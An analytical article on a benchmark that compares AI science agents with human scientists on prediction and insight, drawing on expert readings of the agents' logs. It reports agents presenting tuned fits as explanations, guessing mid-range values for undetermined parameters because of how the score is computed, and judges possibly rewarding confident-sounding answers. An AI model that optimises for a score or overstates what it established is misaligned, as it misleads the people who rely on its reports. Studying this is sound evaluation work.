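On average, the two best agents score 1.4 points below the human reference in predictive accuracy, although the abstract describes the agents as surpassing human scientists on this measure. An agent may well beat the reference on individual problems. The gap in insight is far larger, at 27 points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 40 for GPT-6 Astra.

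Those two agents predict equally well, and a test of prediction alone would have called it a draw. The combined score nearly does so too, but for a different reason. GPT-6 Astra's mechanisms supported fewer insights, but they violated constraints on only ten problems, so fewer of its points were lost. (A problem counts as violated if either judge objects.)

Across the seven models, average prediction and average insight have a rank correlation of about 0.9. When Geng and colleagues compared agents within each problem, the correlation was much weaker, with Kendall's τ averaging 0.20 (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.32). When two agents differed on both measures, the better predictor had the lower insight score in 39.9 percent of comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Strong models therefore tend to be better at both, but prediction errors would be little help in choosing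 between two mechanisms for the same ice shelf.

The insight score can also include things the agent never noticed, because the judge works out part of the answer. In a second evaluation, the judges had no simulator and counted only insights that the agent had found itself. Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4 to 22.7 percent, and the other agents' scores fell too. The second evaluation also had stricter rules. The agent had to have stated each insight and run an experiment specifically to test it, so accidental discoveries made while tuning its program earned no credit. Each explanation could earn credit for only one question. The 22.7 percent is therefore a conservative estimate of what the agent discovered, while the 42.4 percent measures how useful its mechanism would be to a capable reader.

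### Different aims or different abilities

The agents might lack insight because they cannot find it or because they are looking for something else. Geng and colleagues tested this with Claude Fable 5.1 on two problems, the fusion reactor and the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. In one condition, they told the agent that a good mechanism is accurate, can be extended to new cases, and can open up new research. In the other, they gave it the insight questions.

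| Change in the insight part of the combined score | Worm's neural activity | Fusion reactor |
|---|---|---|
| With the broader goal | +10.0 points | +7.9 points |
| With the insight questions | +32.5 points | +15.8 points |

These points are on a different scale from the insight score. If insight carries about 70 percent of the weight in these problems, as it does on average, the broader goal raised the insight score by about 14 and 11 points. The agent scores an average of 27 points below the human reference, so by this estimate a few sentences about the purpose of the work would close a little under half of the gap.

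That is probably too optimistic. The standard instructions already included a request for insights, so the agent had not been aiming only at prediction, and the new text did more than change its aim. For the reactor, the text outlined the explanation that the human scientists had found, describing how the spread of heat and particles sets the plasma's profiles (its temperature and density from centre to edge) and hence the fusion power. Part of the gain could also come from the constraints, because a mechanism that violates one earns no insight points, so a mechanism that now passes would add all of its points at once. Two problems are also too few to say what would happen on the other 24.

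Supplying the questions gives away more. An agent asked why ice's resistance varies with direction learns that it does. The agents in Shetty and Braga-Neto's Alien Universe had a similar advantage when the prompt mentioned an unobserved property of each body. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that supplying the questions is unnatural, since scientists who first see a puzzling phenomenon don't know what insights explaining it will yield.

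Still, once the agent knew what to look for, it gained 32.5 points with the same simulator and the same four hours, producing a mechanism that supported many more insights. Much of what it had lacked on the worm problem was therefore the right questions, not the skill to run the experiments. Eulig found the same with muons and electrons, where agents could calculate the decisive quantity but did not think of it unprompted. This part of the gap matters less for a scientist who brings the questions and uses an agent as an assistant. An agent that works alone has to find the questions too, so evaluating it also means testing whether it can choose what to aim at.

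### What experts found in the logs

Experts also read the logs of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra working on problems in neuroscience and plasma physics, and Geng and colleagues sorted the shortcomings into four types.

Agents built explanations on choices they had not justified. In one problem, the agent had to explain how *C. elegans* navigates toward a smell. Claude Fable 5.1 picked certain neurons to represent turning and steering, and worked out a detailed account of when they fire. It never established that these neurons control the behaviour, and it noted in its log that it had not examined a true left-right steering signal. This is a form of early commitment to a measurement rather than to a law.

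The agents also presented a successful fit as an explanation. One agent was simulating the neural circuit behind the worm's zigzag search for food. It adjusted the strength of a synapse, the connection between two neurons, until the circuit gave the target response, then offered the tuned circuit as the mechanism. The fit shows that the circuit can produce the response at that strength. It is not evidence that the worm's synapse has that strength, or that changing another connection would not have worked as well. To support the claim, the agent could have kept the tuned value fixed and predicted how the circuit responds to a different stimulus.

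A hydrology problem shows how scoring can encourage this. The agent must recover 15 properties of a river's catchment, such as how fast snow melts there, from noisy records of the river's flow. Many of the records do not determine all 15. Claude Fable 5.1 reasoned that, because the score counts the error in each property, the best answer for an undetermined one is the middle of its permitted range. GPT-6 Astra added a penalty that pulls uncertain values toward the middle, which reduced its average error from 0.189 to 0.134. This is sensible estimation, and GPT-6 Astra pointed out that the penalty is no evidence that a catchment has the middle value. But the improvement came from better guesses about properties the records did not determine, and it explained nothing about rivers. Claude Fable 5.1 did make a real finding on this problem, which was that the properties of the ground's upper water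 store can be inferred from the flow only if that store sometimes overflows. Geng and colleagues list this among the agents' good observations.

Some agents noticed an uncertainty and left it unresolved. In the reactor problem, Claude Fable 5.1 suspected that one of its results was a numerical artefact. The simulator sets a minimum for the diffusivity, which measures how readily heat or particles spread. The agent could have tested its suspicion by lowering that minimum and rerunning the simulation, but it did not. A real effect should persist after that change.

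GPT-6 Astra was thorough on the same problem but stopped too soon. It ran 190 simulations, raising or lowering the temperature or density at three places in the plasma and recording how five transport models responded. Some models reacted to temperature gradients, and others to density as well. The experts faulted the agent for not asking whether a different kind of turbulence could improve the reactor's performance. This is a demanding standard, since the problem was only to explain why the predictions disagree, but it is what Geng and colleagues mean by an insight that opens new research.

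The experts also found good experimental practice. In the worm's neural circuit, GPT-6 Astra investigated how inhibition weakens a cell's response to a rhythmic signal. Inhibition normally changes both the cell's voltage and its conductance (how easily current leaks through its membrane). The agent added inhibition and strengthened an excitatory connection to compensate, so that the voltage before the signal was −14.517 millivolts in both versions of the circuit. The response was still 36 times smaller with the added inhibition, so the voltage could not be the cause. Many agents in DiscoverPhysics failed to run experiments like this one, which distinguish between possible explanations.

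### Cautious answers and confident ones

Asked how the worm finds a smell, GPT-6 Astra reported that it had established no navigation mechanism. It said the task did not define which cells to read or how to combine their activity into the signals for turning and steering. It gave a similar answer on a second worm problem and submitted a program that predicts zero for everything until someone fits it to data. Claude Fable 5.1 faced the same gap on both problems, but it chose the cells itself and submitted a full account.

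If the agent's description is right, part of the reason for the low neuroscience scores is how the tasks are written, not a failure to understand worms. The scoring also affects the two responses differently, because a report that claims little will rarely contradict what specialists take for granted, but a judge can't derive much from it either. This may be one reason GPT-6 Astra has both the fewest violated constraints and a much lower insight score than Claude Fable 5.1, though we can't tell from a few printed excerpts how often it held back.

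Agents may also gain an advantage by sounding confident. Geng and colleagues warn that the judges may accept firmly stated conclusions without checking how they follow from the mechanism, and the experts' reviews suggest that some verdicts were too generous. The fusion expert thought Claude Fable 5.1's work on the reactor was better than the other submissions they had reviewed, but closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's. If the judges are more lenient toward fluent agents than toward the human solutions, the true gap in insight is wider than 27 points.

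### The human reference

Other features of the comparison favour the humans. The questions draw partly on insights that human scientists had already published, and the reference solutions come from the same line of work. An agent that took a different approach and explained something the questions don't cover would earn no insight points for it. The human score is still only 69.7 percent, because the experts added questions that the reference solutions cannot answer. Scoring those questions separately from the ones based on published findings would show how large the humans' advantage is. The humans' record of violating no constraints is also less impressive than it looks, because experts in the field wrote the constraints and were unlikely to include one that the accepted work contradicts.

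On the other hand, the agents may have seen some of the answers in training. Blocking web access to a study does not remove it from a model's training data, which may include Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper on ice shelves.

The most obvious inequality between the agents and the scientists is time. Each agent had four hours for a problem on which scientists had published research, and the two best agents came within 1.4 points of that research in prediction. The time limit also ruled out some of the experiments that the reviewers criticised the agents for not running. One criticism in an appendix is that the agents studied the worm's neurons without simulating its behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 had noted in its log for the zigzag problem that the whole-body simulation takes 25 seconds of computing for each simulated millisecond. At that rate, simulating one second of crawling would have taken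 nearly seven hours.
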